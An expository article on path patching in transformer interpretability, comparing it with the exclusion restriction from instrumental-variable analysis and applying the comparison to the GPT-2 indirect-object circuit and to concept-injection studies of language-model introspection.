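# Path patching and the exclusion restriction in transformer interpretability

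## Background: instrumental variables, the residual stream and patching

Path patching is a technique for tracing how a signal travels inside a neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by the workings of its parts. Researchers use it mostly on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, to support claims such as "component A affects the output through component B". This can mean that some of A's effect passes through B, or that all of it does. Economists and epidemiologists rely on the stronger version in their own work, where they call it the exclusion restriction, and they have long argued over when it is justified.

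### Instrumental variables

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether high cholesterol causes heart disease. People with high cholesterol may also eat worse and exercise less, and those habits can damage the heart by themselves. This is called confounding, where a common cause makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. A randomised trial would remove the confounding. Where a trial is impossible or unethical, the researcher can look for an instrumental variable, or instrument, which shifts cholesterol but has no other connection with heart disease.

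A genetic variant can serve. Chance decides which of a parent's variants a child inherits, so people with and without a cholesterol-raising variant resemble the two arms of a trial. Call the instrument Z (the variant), the variable it shifts X (cholesterol) and the outcome Y (heart disease). Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, list three conditions that Z has to meet:

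1. Relevance: Z is associated with X.
2. Independence: Z has no association with the unmeasured confounders of X and Y.
3. Exclusion: Z affects Y only through X.

Let Y(z, x) be the outcome a person would have if someone set the instrument to z and cholesterol to x. Exclusion requires that Y(0, x) = Y(1, x) for every person and every x. This means that switching the variant while holding cholesterol fixed has no effect on the heart.

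The estimate itself is a ratio:

effect of X on Y = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0])

If carriers' cholesterol is 10 units higher and their risk of heart disease is 2 percentage points higher, the ratio is 0.2 points per unit. Interpreting this ratio as the effect of cholesterol requires one more assumption, such as that a unit of cholesterol has the same effect on everyone. The ratio also attributes all 2 points to cholesterol, which is valid only if exclusion holds. If the variant also raises blood pressure, and blood pressure accounts for 1 of the 2 points, the true effect of cholesterol is half the estimate. Geneticists call such a side route horizontal pleiotropy, and Yao and colleagues describe it as widespread.

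Researchers can check relevance by measuring cholesterol in carriers and non-carriers, but they cannot in general verify the other two conditions from data. For example, comparing carriers and non-carriers who have the same cholesterol is not a reliable test of exclusion. A non-carrier with the same level as a carrier probably reached it some other way, perhaps through a poor diet, which may itself harm the heart. The two groups could then differ in heart disease even if exclusion held.

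So researchers defend the exclusion restriction with arguments instead. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), a paper on using language models to find instruments, lists theory, domain expertise and natural experiments as possible grounds for these arguments. *Mining Causality* (2024), on the same topic, calls exclusion restrictions "fundamentally untestable" and the arguments for them often rhetorical. "Untestable" is a little too strong, since some statistical tests can show that an instrument is invalid, though passing them doesn't prove it valid.

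Randomising the instrument does not ensure that the exclusion restriction holds. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin studied how military service in the Vietnam era affected mortality, using men's draft lottery numbers as the instrument. The random lottery satisfies independence, but a man with an unlucky number might have stayed in college to put off conscription, and the extra schooling might have affected his health. Angrist (2022) writes more generally in *Empirical Strategies in Economics* that random assignment satisfies independence, whereas exclusion restrictions are "more controversial".

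### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The text then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the vectors. If xₗ stands for the vectors that enter layer l, then

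xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Attnₗ(xₗ) + MLPₗ(xₗ + Attnₗ(xₗ))

Attn is the output of the layer's attention block, and MLP is the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The perceptron takes its input after the attention block has added its output to the running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Researchers say a component "reads" the stream when it takes the sum as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

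Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, unroll the equation over all layers:

final vectors = x₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

where x₀ is the initial encoding and the sum runs over every layer k. This form shows why routes are hard to isolate. A layer has no means of sending its output to one chosen successor. Whatever it adds at layer 3 sits in the sum that layers 4, 5 and all the rest take as input, and it stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

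Each attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. A head compares a query vector computed at one position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. It turns the matches into attention weights and uses them to mix information from those positions, which it adds to the residual stream.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher its predicted probability. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each block and again before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both omit this step from their equations because, they argue, it amounts to little more than multiplication by a constant for a fixed input.

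### Mary, John and the 26 heads

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a popular test case among interpretability researchers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the task its name in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

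Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"), which is positive when the model finds the right name more probable. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of the sentences. However, the measure compares only the two names, and the right name's average probability was just 49%. That probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used the same task, gives the model's accuracy as 79.7%.

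GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of them, a circuit being a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
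| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another mechanism, which depends on the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
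| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if an experimenter disables the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads and all three kinds of name mover do their work at the last position, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. The circuit alone still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. That is high for the field, where a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour according to Barez and colleagues, though they use a somewhat different measure.

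Disabling all three name movers, however, reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A deliberate search for counterexamples also found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, out of 3.56. So when certain heads in the circuit are missing, something outside its 26 heads matters a great deal. The experiments also left the MLPs untouched, so information could still travel through them.

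### Activation patching and path patching

The usual tool for experiments of this kind is activation patching. An activation is any intermediate value in the model's computation, such as the output of one head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps when applied to the Mary and John sentence:

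1. Choose two matched prompts. The clean prompt is the original sentence. The corrupted prompt changes one thing, for instance the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value.
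4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched clean run.

Wang and colleagues did almost exactly this with the S-inhibition heads, which are four of the model's 144 heads. When they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, the average logit difference (still "Mary" minus "John") moved from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". That is nearly the full change, because the task is symmetrical in the two names and a full run on the corrupted sentence would give about −3.55.

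Patching can also copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call patching from corrupted to clean noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, denoising either one restores it, but noising only one changes nothing because the other still works.

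The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the giver reveals components that track who is giving, while replacing "Mary" with "Alice" throughout reveals components that carry the name itself. Neither experiment will detect a component that registers only that the sentence is in English, or that a name should come next.

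In ordinary activation patching, a change to the S-inhibition heads' output reaches every later head and MLP through the residual stream, as well as the unembedding. The swing from 3.55 to −3.16 is therefore the total effect of the change through all routes. Wang and colleagues also saw the name movers' attention shift from "Mary" towards the first "John", which fits the idea that the effect runs through the name movers but does not show how much of it does.

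Path patching addresses this by sending the altered value only along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues introduced the method and used it to send a changed S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries while other heads kept receiving the original. The logit difference still dropped markedly. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B only reads A and boosts or dampens the result. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

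### Instrument, mediator and outcome in a transformer

The claim that the S-inhibition heads work through the name movers' queries has the same parts as the cholesterol study.

| Role | Health study | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument (Z) | Genetic variant | Upstream activation: the S-inhibition heads' output |
| Mediator (X) | Cholesterol | Downstream component: the name movers' queries |
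| Outcome (Y) | Heart disease | Logit difference between "Mary" and "John" |
| Bypass | Blood pressure | Any other component that reads the S-inhibition heads' output and affects the logits |

Wang and colleagues and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues both present path patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, a neighbouring branch of statistics that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Interpretability researchers do not usually describe their work in terms of instrumental variables. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) comes closer to economists' practice by arguing that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. The paper says it adopts only the practice of disclosing assumptions,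 not instrumental variables themselves.

They report that the habit is rare. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second check, of 30 papers, also suggests this, but it is weak evidence because the coders used only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the full text.

Relevance and independence are easy to secure in a transformer. For relevance, the researcher patches the S-inhibition heads and watches whether the name movers' queries change. Independence comes from the patch itself: the experimenter decides when to apply it, and the same inputs always give the same computation, so no hidden common cause stands behind both the patch and the outcome. (Merely comparing activations across ordinary prompts would bring confounding back, since the prompt affects Z, X and Y alike.)

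Intervening on the S-inhibition heads does not guarantee that the exclusion restriction holds, just as random assignment did not guarantee it in the draft lottery. These heads add their output to the residual stream, which every later component reads, so they can affect the model's output through paths other than the name movers' queries.

A researcher with access to a model's internals can set Z and X separately, rerun the computation as often as necessary and record Y each time. Nobody can do the same with a patient, holding cholesterol fixed while swapping the gene. Interpretability researchers can therefore test by experiment at least part of what economists have to argue for. How much of the exclusion restriction does path patching test?

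## What the exclusion restriction claims about an activation

The exclusion restriction can make different claims about an activation, depending on which version a researcher defends. For example, "the S-inhibition heads affect the output only through the name movers' queries" could describe the network's connections, its behaviour on every prompt or its behaviour on average. Each version needs different evidence.

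### The definition

The definition from the cholesterol study carries over to a transformer running one fixed prompt. Y(z, x) is now the logit difference when an experimenter sets the instrument to z and the mediator to x, and the restriction becomes

Y(z, x) = Y(z′, x) for all relevant z, z′ and x

The difference Y(z′, x) − Y(z, x) is the controlled direct effect, the change in the outcome when the instrument changes and the mediator stays at x. The exclusion restriction is the claim that this effect is zero at every x.

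*Network Mendelian randomization*, a paper on genetic instruments, notes that an experiment can estimate the controlled direct effect if the experimenter can manipulate the instrument and the mediator separately. It contrasts this with the natural direct effect, where the mediator stays at the level it would have had without the change in the instrument. No experiment on people can observe the natural direct effect, but in a transformer a researcher can save the mediator's value from one run and paste it into another. The result covers only that one value of the mediator, so the natural direct effect can be zero even when the exclusion restriction fails at other values.

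A useful exclusion claim also specifies which values of z and x are relevant, because almost any such claim would fail at some extreme value. For example, the model does produce the S-inhibition heads' output on another sentence about Mary and John, but it doesn't produce that vector multiplied by a thousand.

### A network with two routes

Suppose a tiny network computes

h = 2z

Y = 3h + z

with z as the instrument and h as the mediator. The extra z in the second line is the bypass. It works like the residual stream, which carries z past h to the output. An experimenter who can overwrite both z and h can produce four runs:

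| | h = 0 | h = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 6 |
| z = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 7 |

If we don't intervene on h, raising z from 0 to 1 moves the network from the top left to the bottom right, a total effect of 7. Raising z while holding h fixed adds 1 in either column, so the controlled direct effect is 1 and the exclusion restriction fails. The remaining 6 passes through h. The two effects sum to the total only because neither route changes the strength of the other, a condition that real networks often don't meet.

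Suppose the researcher cannot overwrite h and uses z as an instrument for it. The ratio from the cholesterol study then estimates the effect of one unit of h as 7/2 = 3.5, but the true effect is 3. In general, if h = az and Y = bh + cz, the ratio equals b + c/a. A given bypass therefore biases the estimate more when the instrument moves the mediator less. If h were 0.1z instead of 2z, the estimate would be 13.

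Setting h directly would give the right answer, but there are two reasons to change it through z instead. First, there may be no clean way to set the mediator. A program can overwrite a head's query, but a feature such as "the model has noticed something odd" might extend over many layers, or nobody may have found it yet. Second, overwriting h can create unnatural activations. In the toy network, h equals 2z unless someone intervenes, so the top right and bottom left runs never occur naturally, and a real network may respond strangely to such a mismatch. Changing z and letting the network compute h keeps the two consistent. But the controlled direct effect is computed from those mismatched runs, so any direct test of exclusion has the same problem.

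### Four strengths of the claim

A researcher who claims that Z affects Y only through X may mean any of four things:

1. The network contains no route from Z to Y that avoids X.
2. Such routes exist, but the controlled direct effect is zero on every input.
3. The controlled direct effect averages zero over a stated distribution of inputs.
4. The controlled direct effect stays below a stated tolerance, such as 5% of the total effect.

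In a residual network, the claim that no other route exists is false by construction. If Z writes to the residual stream at the last position, its output is part of the sum passed to the unembedding, whatever X does in between. If Z writes at an earlier position, it has no direct path to the logits, but any attention head in a later layer can carry its output forward. A researcher can avoid this only by choosing the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, as the mediator X. Every route then passes through X, but the claim means only that later layers get their input from earlier ones.

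But a route may carry no effect. A later component may respond only to certain directions in the residual stream and be unaffected by what Z adds. Whether it is affected depends on the trained weights and the prompt, so the other three versions are empirical claims.

Statisticians usually state the exclusion restriction as a claim about every case. *Going beyond randomised controlled trials to assess treatment effect heterogeneity*, for instance, requires the equality to hold "with probability 1", in effect for every patient. Researchers can refute such a claim with a single prompt but cannot prove it with any finite number. An effect of exactly zero is also unlikely in a transformer, because layer normalisation makes a change in one direction slightly rescale all the others.

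The average version is easier to support with a sample, but opposite effects can cancel. Suppose that Y = 3h + z on half of the prompts and Y = 3h − z on the other half. The controlled direct effect averages zero and the ratio correctly gives 3, even though z also affects Y directly on every prompt. The average can support a claim about the task as a whole, but it cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer. It also depends on the mix of prompts. If three quarters of them were of the first kind, the average direct effect would be 0.5.

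Researchers can realistically hope to establish only the tolerance version. The bypass in the toy network is a seventh of the total effect, about 14%, so the claim passes at a tolerance of 20% and fails at 10%. Researchers should state whether the tolerance applies to the worst prompt or to an average. If they use an average, they should average absolute sizes so that opposite effects don't cancel.

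Lin and Liu list a related assumption behind activation patching, which they call pathway exclusivity: patching must not activate dormant parallel circuits. This concern is separate from the four above. A circuit might be inactive in every ordinary run and become active only because the patch is unusual. The experimenter would then measure the effect of a circuit that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

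### Confounding is a different problem

A bypass is a path from Z to Y that does not pass through X. Confounding comes from further upstream, where an earlier state of the residual stream feeds many later components and so can affect both X and Y.

Adding such a state, u, to the toy network shows the difference:

h = 2z + u

Y = 3h + z + 5u

A researcher who only records activations, on prompts where z happens to stay constant, sees h rise by 1 and Y by 8 whenever u rises by 1. Each unit of h therefore appears to add 8 to Y, but only 3 of this is the real effect of h, and 5 is confounding. If a second researcher sets z at random, u is as likely to be high when z is 1 as when z is 0, so its effect averages out. Changing z from 0 to 1 then raises h by 2 and Y by 7 on average. The ratio is again 3.5 rather than 3, because randomizing z removes the confounding but not the bypass.

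Setting an activation Z overwrites the value earlier layers would have given it. This removes every influence on Z but leaves Z's influence on later layers intact.

| What the researcher does | Confounding | Bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observes Z, X and Y on ordinary prompts | Present | Mixed in with everything else |
| Sets Z and lets X respond | Gone from Z's effects on X and Y | Still part of Z's effect on Y |
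| Sets Z and X | Gone | Visible by itself, as the controlled direct effect |
| Sets X alone | Gone | Plays no part |

When researchers set Z and let X respond, only the effects of Z are free of confounding. If they plot Y against the resulting values of X, u confounds the relationship because it still affects X. When they set nothing, u can also affect Z.

Statistical adjustment is no substitute for setting the activation. *Analysis approaches to address treatment nonadherence in pragmatic trials with point-treatment settings* warns that when exclusion fails, instrumental-variable estimates remain biased whether or not the analyst adjusts for measured confounders. Bryant and Elias show in *Graphical Models and Instrumental Variables* (2019) that adjusting for a variable on the bypass itself sometimes works and sometimes backfires. Their example concerns the effect of a job-training programme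 on earnings, with the distance from a person's home to the programme as the instrument.

If the programme takes place at work, people who live nearby commute less, may spend more hours in the office and may earn more as a result. That is a bypass, and in a linear model the analyst can close it by comparing people who work the same hours. But suppose that efficient workers also work longer hours and earn more, and that nobody has measured efficiency. Among people who work equal hours, those who live far away will then tend to be more efficient. The adjustment creates a new link between distance and earnings, and the analyst can no longer recover the effect of training. If hours don't affect earnings, distance was a valid instrument until the analyst adjusted for hours.

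An employer who could fix everybody's hours would avoid the problem, because hours would no longer depend on efficiency. Patching an activation in a transformer similarly sets its value directly.

### Concept injection

Research on whether language models can report on their own internal states is a good test of these definitions, because there is no obvious way to intervene on the supposed mediator. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this in Anthropic's Claude models using concept injection. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector representing the concept. Lindsey then added this vector to the residual stream while the model answered a prompt that described the experiment and asked whether it detected an injected thought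 and, if so, what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, named the concept correctly and, before mentioning the word, said that it detected a thought. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When the injection was too strong, the model rambled about the concept or wrote gibberish, which Lindsey calls "brain damage", so the relevant range of z is fairly narrow.

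Here Z is the injected vector, Y is the report, and X is some internal recognition that a thought is present. Under the exclusion restriction, the vector changes the report only through that recognition. Lindsey does not put it this way, but Morris and Plunkett (2025) come close in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, which comments on an earlier version of Lindsey's work. They use "causal bypassing" to mean that an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes.

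#### Naming the concept

An activation can easily lead a model to name a concept through a path that bypasses recognition. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that drive a model to say "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", a natural response to the question, and then add "love" only because of the stimulation. The report would be accurate even though the model had not first recognized the concept.

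Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found evidence that this is roughly what happens in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, the name was "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases, whichever concept was injected. Correct names also became much rarer when the injection stopped at the end of the user's message instead of continuing through the reply. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that correct names come from the push.

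*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that points the other way. The researchers injected concepts only into the earlier part of a conversation, so the vector was no longer acting directly on the answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still carried some information about which of nine concepts they had used, and detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. But the altered activations can still affect later positions through attention, so the injection may have made the concept a more likely word without the model recognizing the injection. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection themselves.

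#### Detecting the injection

A bypass is harder to imagine for the "yes" than for the name, because a vector for "bread" has no evident connection to the concept of having received an injection. Morris and Plunkett first wrote that this part of the experiment effectively ruled out a bypass, but later added that it might not. Researchers have since examined two possible bypasses.

One is a general bias towards "yes". Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the rate of "yes" did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald used controls that resembled the original prompt more closely. When they asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a layer without that problem, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16%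 it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so the bias probably explains only part of the detection rate.

A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post suggested the other candidate bypass. The vector may make the model more likely to mention bread, and saying "yes, I detect a thought" lets it do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. The detection rate was 18%, close to the original figure. With only 50 trials, the true rate could be between about 10% and 30%, but the result makes it unlikely that this bypass explains most of the effect.

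#### Visible text and internal routes

One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection is that the vector's influence must not run through text the model has already written. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* to exclude that route. Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They add a concept vector at one of these tokens or at none, and the model must answer with the affected token's label or "none". The prompt is identical with and without the injection, and they score only the logits for the first token of the answer, before the model has written anything. The task also weakens the direct push in the "love" example, since there is no reason to expect a vector for "bread" to favour the label "6" over "3".

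Zou and colleagues tested three small open models. With the digits 0 to 9 in order as labels, the results were:

| Model | Right label, concept vector | Right label, random vector | "None" when nothing was injected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 1% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 93% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. The random vectors had the same length as the concept vectors, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials and did not select the random vectors that way. Llama also gave many false alarms, naming a position on 87% of the prompts without an injection when the digits came in shuffled order.

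Zou and colleagues traced the models' answers to two sets of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model names a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. When the researchers patched in gate outputs from an injection at one position and router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38–40% of trials and the gate's position in 3–5%.

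The design excludes the route through visible text, but not every internal route. The vector enters within the first four layers, so nearly the whole network lies between it and the answer. For example, a disturbed token might simply attract attention, and the router heads might pick up its position without the model representing the disturbance as an injection. Zou and colleagues argue that the model does not translate the vector directly into a label. When they returned the gate heads to their uninjected values, the model answered "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. This shows that the gate heads affect the answer, but not that the injection's whole effect passes through them or that they recognise anything.

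#### The sceptical reply

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the reports involve recognizing an injection at all. They point out that a simple rule, printing "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length exceeds a threshold, would detect many injections without monitoring the model's state in any interesting sense.

Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials to the usual trials with an injection and trials with nothing unusual. In a gaslight trial, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the usual two conditions, but they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections too. That alone is weak evidence, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. The researchers therefore added "textual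 manipulation" as a third answer. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

The disagreement is partly about the choice of mediator. If X is the model registering that something is unusual, these results are compatible with exclusion, because a strange prompt and an injected vector could both work through X. If X is the model recognizing that someone has altered its activations, a general sensitivity to oddness is a path that bypasses X, which violates exclusion. Zou and colleagues take the broader view and count detecting an internal anomaly as a possible first stage of introspection.

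Self-ratings of mood raise a similar difficulty. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate themselves from 0 to 9 on four states, including wellbeing and focus. They also measured each state with a probe, a direction in the residual stream that tracks it. Pushing the activations along a probe shifted the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 model-state pairs. But a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 pairs, so the push may have changed the rating partly through other states.

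#### Holding a candidate mediator fixed

None of these designs measures a controlled direct effect, which requires a mediator that researchers can hold fixed. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a candidate mediator in Gemma 3 27B, a group of features (patterns of activity inside the MLPs) that promote the answer "No" by default and weaken when a vector is injected. They call these features gates, a term Zou and colleagues use for certain attention heads.

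Macar and colleagues then injected concepts while setting the top-ranked gates to their no-injection values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. With the gates at those values and no injection, the model never reports a thought, so in the notation above the controlled direct effect is about 10 percentage points, a quarter of the total effect. Macar and colleagues do not call it a controlled direct effect. To test naming, they made the model begin its answer by affirming that it had detected a thought. Setting the gates to their no-injection values then reduced correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

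If the gates are the mediator, the exclusion restriction fails for both reports, and by much more for naming than for detection. But the detection figure may overstate the bypass. The features come from a separately trained approximation of the MLPs, and Macar and colleagues held them fixed only at the last token of the prompt, so some of the remaining 10 points may have passed through parts of the gating mechanism that the intervention missed.

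## What path patching tests and what it leaves open

Path patching is one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, according to *APP* (2025), a paper on speeding it up. Researchers normally use it to show that an upstream activation affects the output through a chosen component. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the activation has no effect through any other route. To test it, a researcher has to change the signal on every other route while keeping the original signal on the chosen one.

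### The algorithm

In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the researcher picks a sender, whose signal will change, and one or more receivers. For the claim about Mary and John, the sender is an S-inhibition head and the receivers are the name movers' queries. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second sentence and save those activations too. Wang and colleagues use the same sentence template with three unrelated names, which removes the information needed for the task.
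3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the sender's output with its value from the second sentence and freeze every other head at its original output. Record the queries that the name movers would compute from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only the name movers' queries to the recorded values. Everything after them recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched run, and average over many pairs of sentences (more than 200 in their case).

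Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) explain in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that freezing the other heads stops them from reacting to the change and passing their reaction on.

In the final run, the sender keeps its original output. Only the mediator is changed, to the value it would have taken if the sender had changed. A path that bypasses the mediator therefore never carries the new signal, so the procedure cannot detect it.

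Wang and colleagues freeze the heads but let the MLPs recompute, so the measured effect of the sender on the receiver includes indirect paths through MLPs. It excludes paths through other heads, even those that end at the mediator. For example, two of the S-inhibition heads are in layer 7 and two in layer 8, while the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. If a layer 7 head affects the name movers' queries through a layer 8 head, its influence still passes through the queries and does not violate the exclusion restriction. But path patching from the layer 7 head alone leaves that influence out.

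*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant of path patching without freezing, so its scores include the effects of these detours. As the paper notes, the scores therefore do not establish direct communication between two heads. This is not a problem for studying the exclusion restriction, which allows the instrument to affect the mediator by any route.

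### Patching one path or all the others

In the toy network from the previous section, h = 2z and Y = 3h + z. Suppose z is 0 in the original run and 1 in the second run. Path patching through h computes h from the new z, which gives 2, and inserts that value into a run where z is still 0. The output rises from 0 to 6.

If the direct term is cz instead of z, where c can be any number, path patching still returns 6, because z is 0 in the final run and so cz is too. The complement test instead holds h at 0 and sets z to 1 on the direct route, so the output changes by c.

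| Direct coefficient c | Path patching through h | Complement test | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 60 | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| −6 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

The exclusion restriction holds only in the top row. With c = 60, the path through h accounts for a small fraction of z's total effect on the output, and with c = −6, changing z does not change the output. Path patching cannot distinguish these networks from one another.

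A researcher who also knows the total effect could subtract to get the correct bypass, 7 − 6 = 1. But subtraction is valid only if neither route changes the strength of the other and both measurements use the same replacement values. Wang and colleagues didn't meet the second condition in their experiments on the S-inhibition heads. They measured the total effect using sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, but used three unrelated names for path patching, so the two results can't be combined to show how much of the effect bypasses the name movers' queries.

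### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the complement test into their version of path patching. A researcher names the paths that are supposed to matter, then feeds the original prompt to those paths and a different prompt to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. The hypothesis that only the paths through X matter is the same claim as an exclusion restriction, although they do not mention exclusion restrictions.

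One obstacle is that a component usually lies on several paths and has only one output at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by rewriting the network so that each path has its own copy of every component on it, back to its own copy of the input. In the toy network, z feeds both h and Y, so the rewritten version has two copies:

Y = 3(2z₁) + z₂

To test whether z affects Y only through h, the researcher leaves z₁ at 0 and sets z₂ to 1. The output changes by 1, which is the part of the effect that the hypothesis fails to explain. Averaging the size of this change over many pairs of prompts gives the average unexplained effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then compare it with the average total effect, the change when every path receives the new prompt:

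proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

The toy hypothesis scores 1 − 1/7, or 86%. This score is the tolerance version of the exclusion restriction from the previous section, with the bypass expressed as a share of the total. It is 100% when the other paths make no difference, and it can fall below zero if changing them alone moves the output further than changing all the paths.

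### Why a large path effect is not enough

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of someone turning around in a room and asked what the person would see. They then patched the path from each attention head to the logits and interpreted paths with a large effect as "essential contributors to the model's decision".

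An argument from a large path effect to the claim that the upstream activation works through that path needs several steps:

1. Changing the signal on this path alone changes the output a lot.
2. The path therefore carries an effect on these prompts.
3. No other path from the same activation carries a comparable effect.
4. The activation therefore works through this path.

Path patching establishes the first step, and the second follows from it. It provides no evidence for the third, and without the third step we can conclude only that some of the effect travels along this path. A large effect does not make a path essential either. The three name movers in GPT-2 small have some of the largest direct effects on the logits, yet the model does the task almost as well without them.

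In a further check, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they disabled more of their top-ranked heads but stayed stable when they disabled random ones, so the top-ranked heads do matter as a group. But other routes can also contribute a lot, as a test of one head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows. This head attends strongly to the word "unknown", the correct answer when the description doesn't settle what the person would see. Disabling it reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.78% to 40.73%, so the head promotes that answer, but the model often gives it without the head.

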